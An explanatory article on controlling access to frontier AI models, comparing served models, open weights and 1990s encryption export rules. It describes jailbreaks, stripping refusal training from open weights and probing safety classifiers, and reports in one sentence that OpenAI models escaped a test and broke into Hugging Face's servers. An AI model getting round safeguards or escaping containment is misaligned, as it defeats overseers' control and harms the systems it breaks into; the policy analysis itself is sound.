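# Controlling access to frontier AI models: weights, APIs and jailbreak risk

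## Software that is handed over and models that are served

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order followed a report that users could get past Fable 5's protections against misuse. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

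Critics cited a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States used export law to restrict encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought those rules in court, argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the report behind the order, joked in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* about printing T-shirts with "this shirt is a munition" on the back, as opponents of the encryption rules once did.

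The comparison has a weak point, which is that an encryption program is a file that can end up anywhere, while Fable 5 is a service that runs on computers its owner controls. How much this difference matters depends on what the owner can do at each stage of a request, and on whether people denied access lose anything they could not get elsewhere.

### A file in someone else's hands

A program is a set of instructions stored in a file. Programmers write it as source code, which people can read, and a tool usually translates that into object code, which the computer executes. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it at almost no cost, so one download can become a million copies without the author's involvement or knowledge. The copies run on other people's machines, and they still work as before if the author goes bankrupt, changes their mind or receives a government order. Taking the program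 off a website stops new downloads from that website but doesn't affect existing copies.

Some commercial software checks in with its maker's server before it will start, and the maker can shut that server down. But this control lies in the server, and a determined user with the file can often remove the check. The free-software movement made the user's independence a principle, holding that users should have the freedom to "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" their software (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024, *Open-Access AI*).

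AI models can be distributed the same way. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a model's weights as the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Such a model is less open than the term "open source" usually implies, because the developer may keep the training data private, and outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch without that data. They can still adjust the weights, however. Nobel and colleagues cite "badLlama", a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model from which outsiders had removed all the original protections.

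### One request to a served model

With a served model, the weights stay on the provider's machines. The user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the user never sees the weights, the model's internal design or its source code. Anthropic documents in some detail what happens between the prompt and the answer, so its models are a convenient example. A programmer might, for instance, ask Fable 5 to review a piece of code.

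A customer needs an account with Anthropic to use Claude directly. In June 2026, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from a Washington think tank, the controls on opening one amounted to an email address, an internet address and a registration form. The form did not ask for nationality, and a customer could disguise her location with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. Anthropic can refuse the account or close it later. It knows much less about people who reach Claude through another company's product, where the account may belong to that company. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality.

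The programmer's software then sends the request through the API, the interface that customers' programs use to exchange requests and answers with a model. The request contains the name of a model, a cap on the length of the answer, and the text of the question. Anthropic's computers can reject it if it fails a format check or if the customer has sent too many requests. Anthropic also controls what each model name provides. It can stop serving a model under that name, as it did in June, or put different protections behind different names. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, they were the same underlying model, with strong safeguards for the public and some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If a developer published two such versions as files, it could not restrict access to the less protected one for long, since anyone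 who had it could pass it on.

"Safeguards" here covers everything a provider adds to stop misuse, including training the model to refuse requests and closing accounts. The next safeguard on the path is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If it blocks the request, the programmer gets no answer from Fable 5. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, her software instead receives a normal reply with no content, marked as a refusal and usually labelled with a reason, such as cyber harm, biological harm or help with building a competing AI model.

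Instead of only refusing a blocked request, the provider can pass it to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's case) and tell the user it has done so. API developers have to turn this feature on themselves. Once a conversation has fallen back, the system can send its later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic also bills blocked requests about biology and competing models, even when the customer receives no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It does not bill cyber refusals that arrive before any output, but they still count towards the customer's request allowance. Someone probing the classifier for gaps therefore loses money or quota on each failed try, which doesn't happen when testing a file on a private machine.

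If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse it because it was trained to. That refusal arrives as ordinary text, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to handle it differently from a classifier's block. If Anthropic ever published the weights, they would include the refusal training, but nobody who downloaded them would have to run the classifier.

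A served model often sends its answer a few words at a time, and a classifier can stop the answer partway through. The developer guide says to discard the fragment, but by then it is on the customer's computer. The provider can block the next answer, but it can't retrieve fragments or complete answers already delivered, which are ordinary files. R Street Institute pointed out that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the reply to a foreigner.

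Finally, a provider can log what passes through its models. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It said it would not train new models on the data and would record every time a person looked at it. A log can expose an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests, which a classifier reading one exchange could easily miss. It also leaves the provider holding its customers' confidential work, so how much a provider can record depends partly on what its customers will accept. Business customers objected to Anthropic's policy, and according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, the company responded with a scheme it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic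 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the scheme provides privacy equivalent to keeping no data while still letting the company police malicious use.

The provider can change any of these stages between one request and the next. After the June report, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique and put it in front of Fable 5 before the model came back. Users didn't have to install anything and couldn't keep the old version. When the developer of a downloaded program fixes a flaw, they can only publish an update and rely on users to install it. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging for every user.

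### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours, so the user doesn't need a new jailbreak for each task. A report that someone has "jailbroken" a model is hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind they found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the June finding narrow and said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The company also expects someone to find universal ones eventually.

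Even a universal jailbreak does not give an attacker the model's weights. The attacker still has to send requests to the provider's computers through an account, subject to whatever monitoring the provider has in place, and can lose access at any moment. Anthropic relies on this. It says it aims to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce and to catch successful ones quickly by monitoring traffic. Whether this prevents damage depends on how much an attacker can do before being detected.

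### Export controls

Export controls are laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system that Commerce used in June. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export includes sending an item out of the United States and also releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind, called a deemed export, counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a French colleague may therefore have exported it to France under this rule. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, permanent US residents and certain people with protected status are exempt.

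The rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which suggests its drafters were worried about foreigners learning how the technology works. Weights fit that concern fairly well, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Answers from a served model fit it badly, and in June lawyers could not agree on whether sending a prompt and reading the reply is an export at all. The best argument that it is one rests on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A customer who collects enough answers can use them to reproduce some of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights.

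### Four questions

Four specific questions help in judging whether control over a given model will work. Knowing only that the model is software, or that it runs on its developer's servers, is not enough.

No one can recall a published file, but Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by R Street Institute's account both models were off worldwide by midnight. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also reported the shutdown, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter. The shutdown ended future use of the models, but customers kept the answers they had already saved and anything they had trained on them.

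Keeping chosen people out is harder for a provider than keeping everyone out. In the June episode, Anthropic cut off everyone in an evening but had no way to cut off only chosen people. A request to Fable 5 passes several points at which the provider can stop it, so R Street Institute goes too far in concluding that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as warehouses and serial numbers, and that a cloud service has none. Anthropic's difficulty was that it did not know who its customers were. A provider can collect that information in advance if it is willing to serve fewer people, as Anthropic already did with Mythos 5. Disguised locations and borrowed accounts remain a problem for any service open to the public.

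The effect of a cut-off depends partly on what trade lawyers call foreign availability, the extent to which people can get a controlled item from sources the control does not reach. EFF argued in June that other developers were already closing the gap with Mythos, and Luta Security's Moussouris predicted that many foreign and open-weight systems would match both models within months. If they are right, a cut-off takes a tool away from defenders and does little to slow attackers. Even so, a delay of a few months may be worth having if defenders use it to repair their software.

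In the encryption dispute, anyone who had the program had all of it, so there was no need to ask what breaking its safeguards would add. With a served model, a jailbreak matters to the extent that it lets an attacker do something that freely available tools do not. Anthropic calls this the capability gain and has proposed it as one of the measures by which the industry should rank jailbreaks. The gain should be measured against the weaker models and ordinary hacking tools that the attacker could use anyway, because almost any jailbreak would look alarming compared with having no AI at all. The gain can also shrink over time. A jailbreak that opens up something new in June may add very little by December, even if it still works, because by then an open-weight model can do the same job.

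## PGP and the US encryption export rules, 1991 to 2000

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used much longer keys than US export rules allowed. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalled giving it to two friends to distribute. One posted it on Peacenet, an internet service that political activists worldwide could use. The other put it on bulletin boards around the United States and in a Usenet newsgroup, a public forum copied between computers in many countries. This friend marked the newsgroup post "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann thought the tag controlled where the network sent the file, but it was only a note to readers.

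Volunteers from around the world soon offered to help, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released PGP 2.0 for several kinds of computer and in about ten foreign languages. US Customs took an interest shortly afterwards. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history by Jarvis and Martin based partly on interviews with former officials, dates the formal investigation to 1993. By then the government could not have withdrawn the program by acting against Zimmermann, because people abroad had the source code and were helping to write it.

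Exporting such software without a licence was a felony, and Zimmermann faced up to 51 months in prison. He said that other people had put PGP on the internet. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) admitted that he had wanted it to spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments. He had kept quiet about this during the investigation because admitting it would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. The US attorney closed the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* that this left no clear ruling on whether putting software on the internet counts as exporting it.

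While he was under investigation, Zimmermann also had MIT Press publish PGP's entire source code as a printed book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explained that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library. Readers could scan the pages to recreate a working program. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the publisher chose a typeface that scanners read easily, and the government never challenged the book.

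The same route worked again for PGP 5.0. Farber (1997), in *Encryption detour discovered from PC week*, passed on a news report that a perfect copy of the source code had appeared on the University of Oslo's website without breaking US law, although sending it abroad on a disk would have been illegal. Scanning thousands of pages is tedious, but only one group had to do it.

### Why encryption counted as a munition

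After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armed forces. The State Department therefore put encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, and kept it there long after banks and software companies began to need it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on which exports to license.

Being on that list made a product much harder to sell. The Commerce Department ran a separate, milder system for goods with both civilian and military uses, and could approve whole categories of product for whole groups of countries. From 1969, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), Congress also recommended that licensing take foreign availability into account. A munition, by contrast, needed its own licence naming the actual customer, and a company selling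 through shops and resellers often could not name one. According to Diffie and Landau, the law on munitions did not consider whether a ban would work, so officials could refuse an export even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that products using approved methods with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick export approval. The limit probably satisfied neither side. An ordinary personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month, so the encryption was too weak to protect business plans or personnel records. But interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, so even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it.

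### 40 bits and 128 bits

A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying every 128-bit key therefore takes 2^88 (roughly 3 × 10^26) times as much work as trying every 40-bit key.

*Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997) describes how a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with 120 workstations and a few supercomputers. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke one in 3.5 hours with a network of 250 computers that tested 100 billion keys an hour. Trying all the 40-bit keys at that speed would take 11 hours, but Goldberg was a little lucky and found the right one after about a third of them.

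The same network would need about 82 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). For 128-bit keys, it would need about 3.9 × 10^23 years. A trillion such networks would still need about 390 billion years, or about 28 times the age of the universe.

These figures apply only to an attacker who has to guess the key, and a long key does not help if the software around it is faulty. Goldberg and a colleague, David Wagner, also discovered that Netscape's browser did not choose its keys randomly enough, which let them work out a key in less than a minute.

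### Checking who downloads

Netscape made one of the first popular web browsers, and the export rules led it to produce two versions. Katz (1996), the company's general counsel, told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz* that Netscape could sell 128-bit products in the United States and Canada but could readily export only 40-bit ones, apart from a narrow category for financial transactions. Shops could sell the 128-bit version over the counter, but to offer it online, Netscape needed a way to tell where a downloader was.

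The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already faced this problem because it distributed PGP to users in North America. Atkins (1995) described the site's two defences in *Re: CJR returned to sender*, a post to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. The site kept PGP in a hidden directory whose name changed every 30 minutes, and it looked up the name of the visitor's computer and checked it against a list of acceptable ones.

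A visitor to MIT's PGP site first had to answer questions about export law and licensing. The visitor's computer then had to have a name ending in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca, or be on a list of exceptions (Schiller, 1996, *Re: Why can't I get PGP from MIT*). This was a crude test of location, because a company anywhere could register a .com name and Americans whose provider used .net had to ask for an exception. Schiller, who looked after the site in his spare time, was getting about 20 such requests a day.

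Netscape's download check required more information. In July 1996, after long delays, the State Department allowed the company to offer its browser with strong encryption online. *Reuters coverage of the Netscape release* (Allen, 1996) relayed a news report that officials had worried about people overseas downloading it, possibly including terrorist groups. Weinstein (1996), who worked at Netscape, explained in *Re: Netscape download requirements* that the company had agreed to collect each person's name, address, email address and telephone number and keep them in case investigators needed them. The download page warned users that giving false information could break the arms-export rules.

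The server also checked the answers for consistency. When Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, entered a New York area code with his Cleveland address, the server reported an error. Green (1996), in *Re: "address verification databases"?*, replied that the US version was already on the usual download sites abroad and suggested that Junger get it there next time. Microsoft had similar trouble with the strong version of its browser, Internet Explorer. According to Microsoft's *Unable to Download 128-Bit Version of Internet Explorer*, its server checked the user's internet address against internet providers' registration records and could refuse legitimate users whose office network hid those details.

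Stricter checks would not have kept the file inside the United States, because one person could post it abroad. Suppose 10,000 people pass a check, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of putting the file on a foreign site. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Once the first copy appears abroad, everyone else can avoid the check. Customers of a served model receive its answers rather than the model itself, so they have no copy to leak.

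### Encryption products made abroad

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners did not need American encryption software, and cited surveys of similar products made outside the United States.

| Survey | Foreign products | US products | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 143 | 133 | Jarvis and Martin |
| December 1996 | 570, from 28 countries | 823 | Denning |
| December 1997 | 656, from 29 countries | 963 | Hoffman and colleagues |
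| May 1999 | 805, from 35 countries | not recounted | Hoffman and colleagues |

The Software Publishers Association, an industry lobby group, published the first count. The later counts come from a survey that Trusted Information Systems, a security company, ran until 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated that survey. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, helped pay for the update. That is a reason for some caution, but the report lists the products and their makers, so readers could check the count.

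The more serious problem is that a count of products does not measure their use or quality. A program with a few dozen users adds as much to the total as a browser with millions. Hoffman and colleagues identified at least 167 foreign products that used one of five methods stronger than DES, about a fifth of the total. They judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which they summarise, was less favourable, noting that some foreign products might be weaker than advertised and that customers had no way to tell.

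The surveys do establish that a determined buyer in another country could find strong encryption. They leave open how many people actually used it.

### Source code as speech

The printed PGP book raised the question of why text protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution in a book should lose that protection on a disk. Phil Karn, an engineer, tested this with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classed a disk with the same code as a munition. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed his case, calling the export of the disk a political question.

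Daniel Bernstein had more success in California. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a freely exportable type of mathematical function into an encryption system. He sued in 1995 for the right to publish it without a licence. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that requiring a government licence before publication was a prior restraint, a kind of restriction that courts rarely accept.

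In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel agreed with her. They reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadline for a decision. The judges did not rule that all software is speech, and their ruling did not cover object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then changed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

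Peter Junger, a law professor, also challenged the export rules in court. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website and teach them to classes that included foreign students. A federal judge in Ohio ruled against him in 1998, mainly on the ground that source code is functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas.

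This opinion still stands, unlike the one in Bernstein, but it did not strike down the export rules. The court returned the case to the lower court to consider the newly revised rules, and said that judges should take into account what encryption code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. Neither ruling covers compiled programs, let alone model weights, which people cannot read as an explanation of anything.

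### The rules change

In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The State Department staff who had handled them moved too, so companies expected little to change. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that keeps a spare key so that the authorities can read messages with legal permission. Commerce also made exceptions. Glenn forwarded an announcement from Netscape that it could now export a 128-bit browser for use with certified banks (*Netscape, 128-bit export*, 1997). The government relaxed the rules on 56-bit products in September 1998, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit products.

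The larger change came on January 14, 2000, when the government began letting companies export most retail encryption products, of any key length, after a single review. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online as long as they told the government. The government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*. Netscape began offering its strong-encryption browser outside North America, InternetNews reported in *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

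Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal to several pressures, of which leaked software was only one. Online commerce needed encryption. Programmers abroad could add it to open-source software without any American company's help. The US military wanted to buy ordinary commercial products, which would not be secure enough if manufacturers had to design them to meet the export rules. Congress was also close to loosening the rules itself, and a bill to do so had cleared all five House committees that had to consider it.

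### Did the controls stop anyone?

In June 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch used this history to argue that export controls "didn't stop anyone". That is nearly true of people who looked for strong encryption. They could get PGP from a foreign site, buy one of the products in the surveys, or upgrade a weak American browser. Denning mentions SafePassage, a foreign add-on that gave the 40-bit versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers 128-bit protection.

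But most people never went looking for encryption and used whatever came with their software. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, conclude that they worked "remarkably" well in reducing the use of encryption, both in the United States and abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales overseas. Building a separate secure version for the home market was expensive, and it made clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many manufacturers therefore sold only the weaker version everywhere. Commerce and the NSA, which ran the policy, also acknowledged in their study that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving security.

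PGP did little to fill the gap. Schneier, Denning and others whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed remembered it as far too difficult for an average user. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told them that the agency would happily have accepted a deal in which only companies making less than $10 million a year wrote encryption software, because it expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. But Zimmermann remembers Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, telling him in 2004 that the agency had worried that PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong encryption. The two accounts are compatible if the NSA cared less about PGP's existing users than about the software other people might write after studying its code.

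Figures for web traffic support the same conclusion. In a 2024 post on his blog, cr.yp.to, Bernstein wrote that 95% of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA. An attacker breaks RSA, a public-key method, by factoring a large number rather than by trying every key, so its key lengths are not comparable with the 40 and 128 bits above. A 512-bit key is a number of about 155 digits. Researchers had factored a 130-digit number in 1996, and RSA's own laboratory recommended keys of at least 230 digits.

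The encryption in exported browsers was too weak for online banking, so German banks turned to Brokat, a German company that added stronger encryption. Hoffman and colleagues quote a US advisory committee's finding that Brokat grew from almost nothing to half of the European internet banking market in about four years. The banks got strong encryption, but they had to buy it separately, and an American company lost the business. Katz expected Netscape to lose at least $40 million of European sales in 1996 alone. She was asking Congress to change the law, so her estimate is probably high.

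Encryption spread slowly partly because of the export rules, but also because it was hard to build in and few customers were asking for it. Denning cites a December 1996 survey of about 650,000 public websites, in which only 10% offered any encrypted connection, although the rules did not stop the other 90% from offering a 40-bit one. Outsiders cannot tell how much useful intelligence the NSA gained from the delay.

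Some of the harm outlasted the rules. Many programs kept their weak export settings for years so they could still communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which let someone intercepting a connection trick some browsers and websites into using 512-bit export keys.

TechCrunch's claim is therefore too broad. The controls failed to stop individuals from sharing files, but for most of the 1990s they restrained large companies, which obeyed because they had sales and licences to lose. Companies that serve AI models through APIs are in the same position, so an export rule can be enforced against them much more easily than against PGP's volunteers, though it would not restrain a foreign competitor like Brokat.

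### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

Export controls on security software returned in 2013, and this time defenders objected most. Several dozen countries, including the United States, coordinate their lists of controlled exports through the Wassenaar Arrangement. That year they added tools and technology connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. They wanted to restrict the sale of spying tools to repressive governments.

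But people who repair software exchange much of the same information. To fix a flaw, a developer often needs to know exactly how an attack on it works, and whoever found the flaw may live in another country. Moussouris of Luta Security, who served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the rule, writes that its wording accidentally covered reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. A researcher might therefore have needed a licence to warn a foreign company that its product was unsafe.

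In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt both activities. The exemptions depend on why people share the information, because the same technical details may help someone repair a system or break into it. Criminals would not have applied for licences, so the delays that worried Moussouris would have affected almost only defenders.

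## Open-weight models: publishing the file itself

The closest AI counterpart to PGP is a model whose developer publishes the weights. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. As with PGP, neither the company nor any government can recall the copies people have downloaded since.

Open-weight models differ from PGP in size and cost. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, ran on a home computer and improved because volunteers rewrote it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about a million floppy disks. Volunteers can adjust it, but building its successor requires training data and very expensive computing time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the recipe for its training data. The supply of new open-weight models therefore depends on a few companies, which governments can pressure in a way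 they never could pressure PGP's volunteers.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to its download page. Storing them would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, but only 1.4 terabytes at four bits each.

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July. The two models have the same number of parameters, so K3's file size is a good guide to K3.1 Pro's. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, gives the size of the K3 download as about 1.56 terabytes. Most of K3's weights use the four-bit format, but some parts need more precision, which makes the file larger than it would be if every weight used four bits.

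K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters to process each word or word fragment. The next word or fragment may need different parameters, so all of them have to be held in the memory of the GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models. The chipmaker AMD (2026) fitted K3 onto one server with eight of its MI355X GPUs. Each GPU has 288 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) and held about 191 GiB of weights.

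Hyperstack used Nvidia's older H100, which has about 79 GiB of memory. Splitting the weights across 16 H100s would put 91 GiB on each, more than they can hold. K3's internal dimensions do not divide evenly among any number between 16 and 32, so Hyperstack used 32. The model was ready to answer questions 11 minutes after launch. Renting the 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, which is $1,536 a day or about $560,000 a year, but this was a discount rate for spare machines that the company can take back at any time.

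A criminal group or a medium-sized company could afford that. Most users will not need to run the model themselves, because they can pay per request to use it through a company that already hosts it. A hosting company can monitor its customers and turn them away, much as Anthropic can, but a customer who dislikes its rules can go to another host or rent the chips directly. Smaller open-weight models need far less computing power. Mozilla describes one that runs on a farmer's phone in East Africa and diagnoses diseased cassava leaves without a signal.

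### Why safeguards do not bind the holder

Refusal training is the only safeguard on a served model that comes with the weights, and whoever holds the weights can change it with further training. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), refusal training is often easy to reverse. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open-weight models in any case. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals without much effort.

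A developer can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. This should be harder to undo than refusal training, because someone with the weights would have to supply the missing knowledge. But hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot was improving those at the same time. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the model, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

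Governments worry that published weights can't be withdrawn, but this permanence also protects users. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and no one can cut off its access overnight, the way Fable 5's customers lost theirs.

Defenders have already relied on this freedom. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly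 as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

### Export law and published weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list of controlled exports. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $140 million at Hyperstack's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

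The rule exempted published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send a powerful model to even one customer in many countries, but not to publish the weights for anyone to download. This exemption followed a long-standing principle of export law, which generally does not restrict published information. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

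A ban on published weights would need some other legal basis. Stout (2026), who opposes such a ban, reviews the options in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. The government could add Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, but this would not stop an American from downloading Moonshot's model. The president has emergency powers over foreign trade, but the statute that grants them exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks rules aimed at services and transactions would fare better in court.

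Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reported in September 2026 that Washington had debated banning open weights and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary scheme to review the cyber risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly does not cover open ones.

### Are weights speech?

Any ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. In 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, led a public comment warning the government that courts might object to export controls on publishing weights. They cited Bernstein and later cases that treated source code as protected speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that this argument stretches those cases too far.

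Rozenshtein reads Bernstein narrowly, as establishing only that code can be speech. On this reading, whether a particular piece of code gets protection depends on whether people use it to communicate. Source code can pass this test, but even an expert cannot understand billions of weights by reading them. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them.

On this view, containing information does not by itself make weights speech. Rozenshtein borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the appeals court's reasoning in Junger. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, nearly every object and action would count as speech, since each conveys information about itself.

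Supporters of a right to publish can cite the trial judge in Bernstein, who went further than the appeals court by protecting object code as well as source code. She reasoned that object code still contains the text of the source program. If machine-readable ones and zeros can be speech, weights might be too. But the comparison is loose, because object code is translated from something a person wrote, while weights are produced by automated training.

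The argument from science seems stronger the more researchers study weights directly. AISI has a team whose safety research requires access to weights, so a ban on publishing them could impede the scientific exchange that the 2024 comment defended. Rozenshtein considers the similar argument that weights are a kind of scientific data, but replies that their primary use is still to make a machine do something.

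He allows for exceptions. A ban might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. In 2024 he thought this would seldom matter, because most people used models through the cloud and did not need the weights. That answer is less reassuring after the June 2026 order, which cut off cloud access too. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights as a political protest. The government could still win if it showed that it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

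Even with these exceptions, Rozenshtein has the better of the argument about a general right.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and the research group Epoch AI have measured it for general ability. AISI's study and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, measure it for hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures and uses a general index designed for comparing models over time.

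| Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
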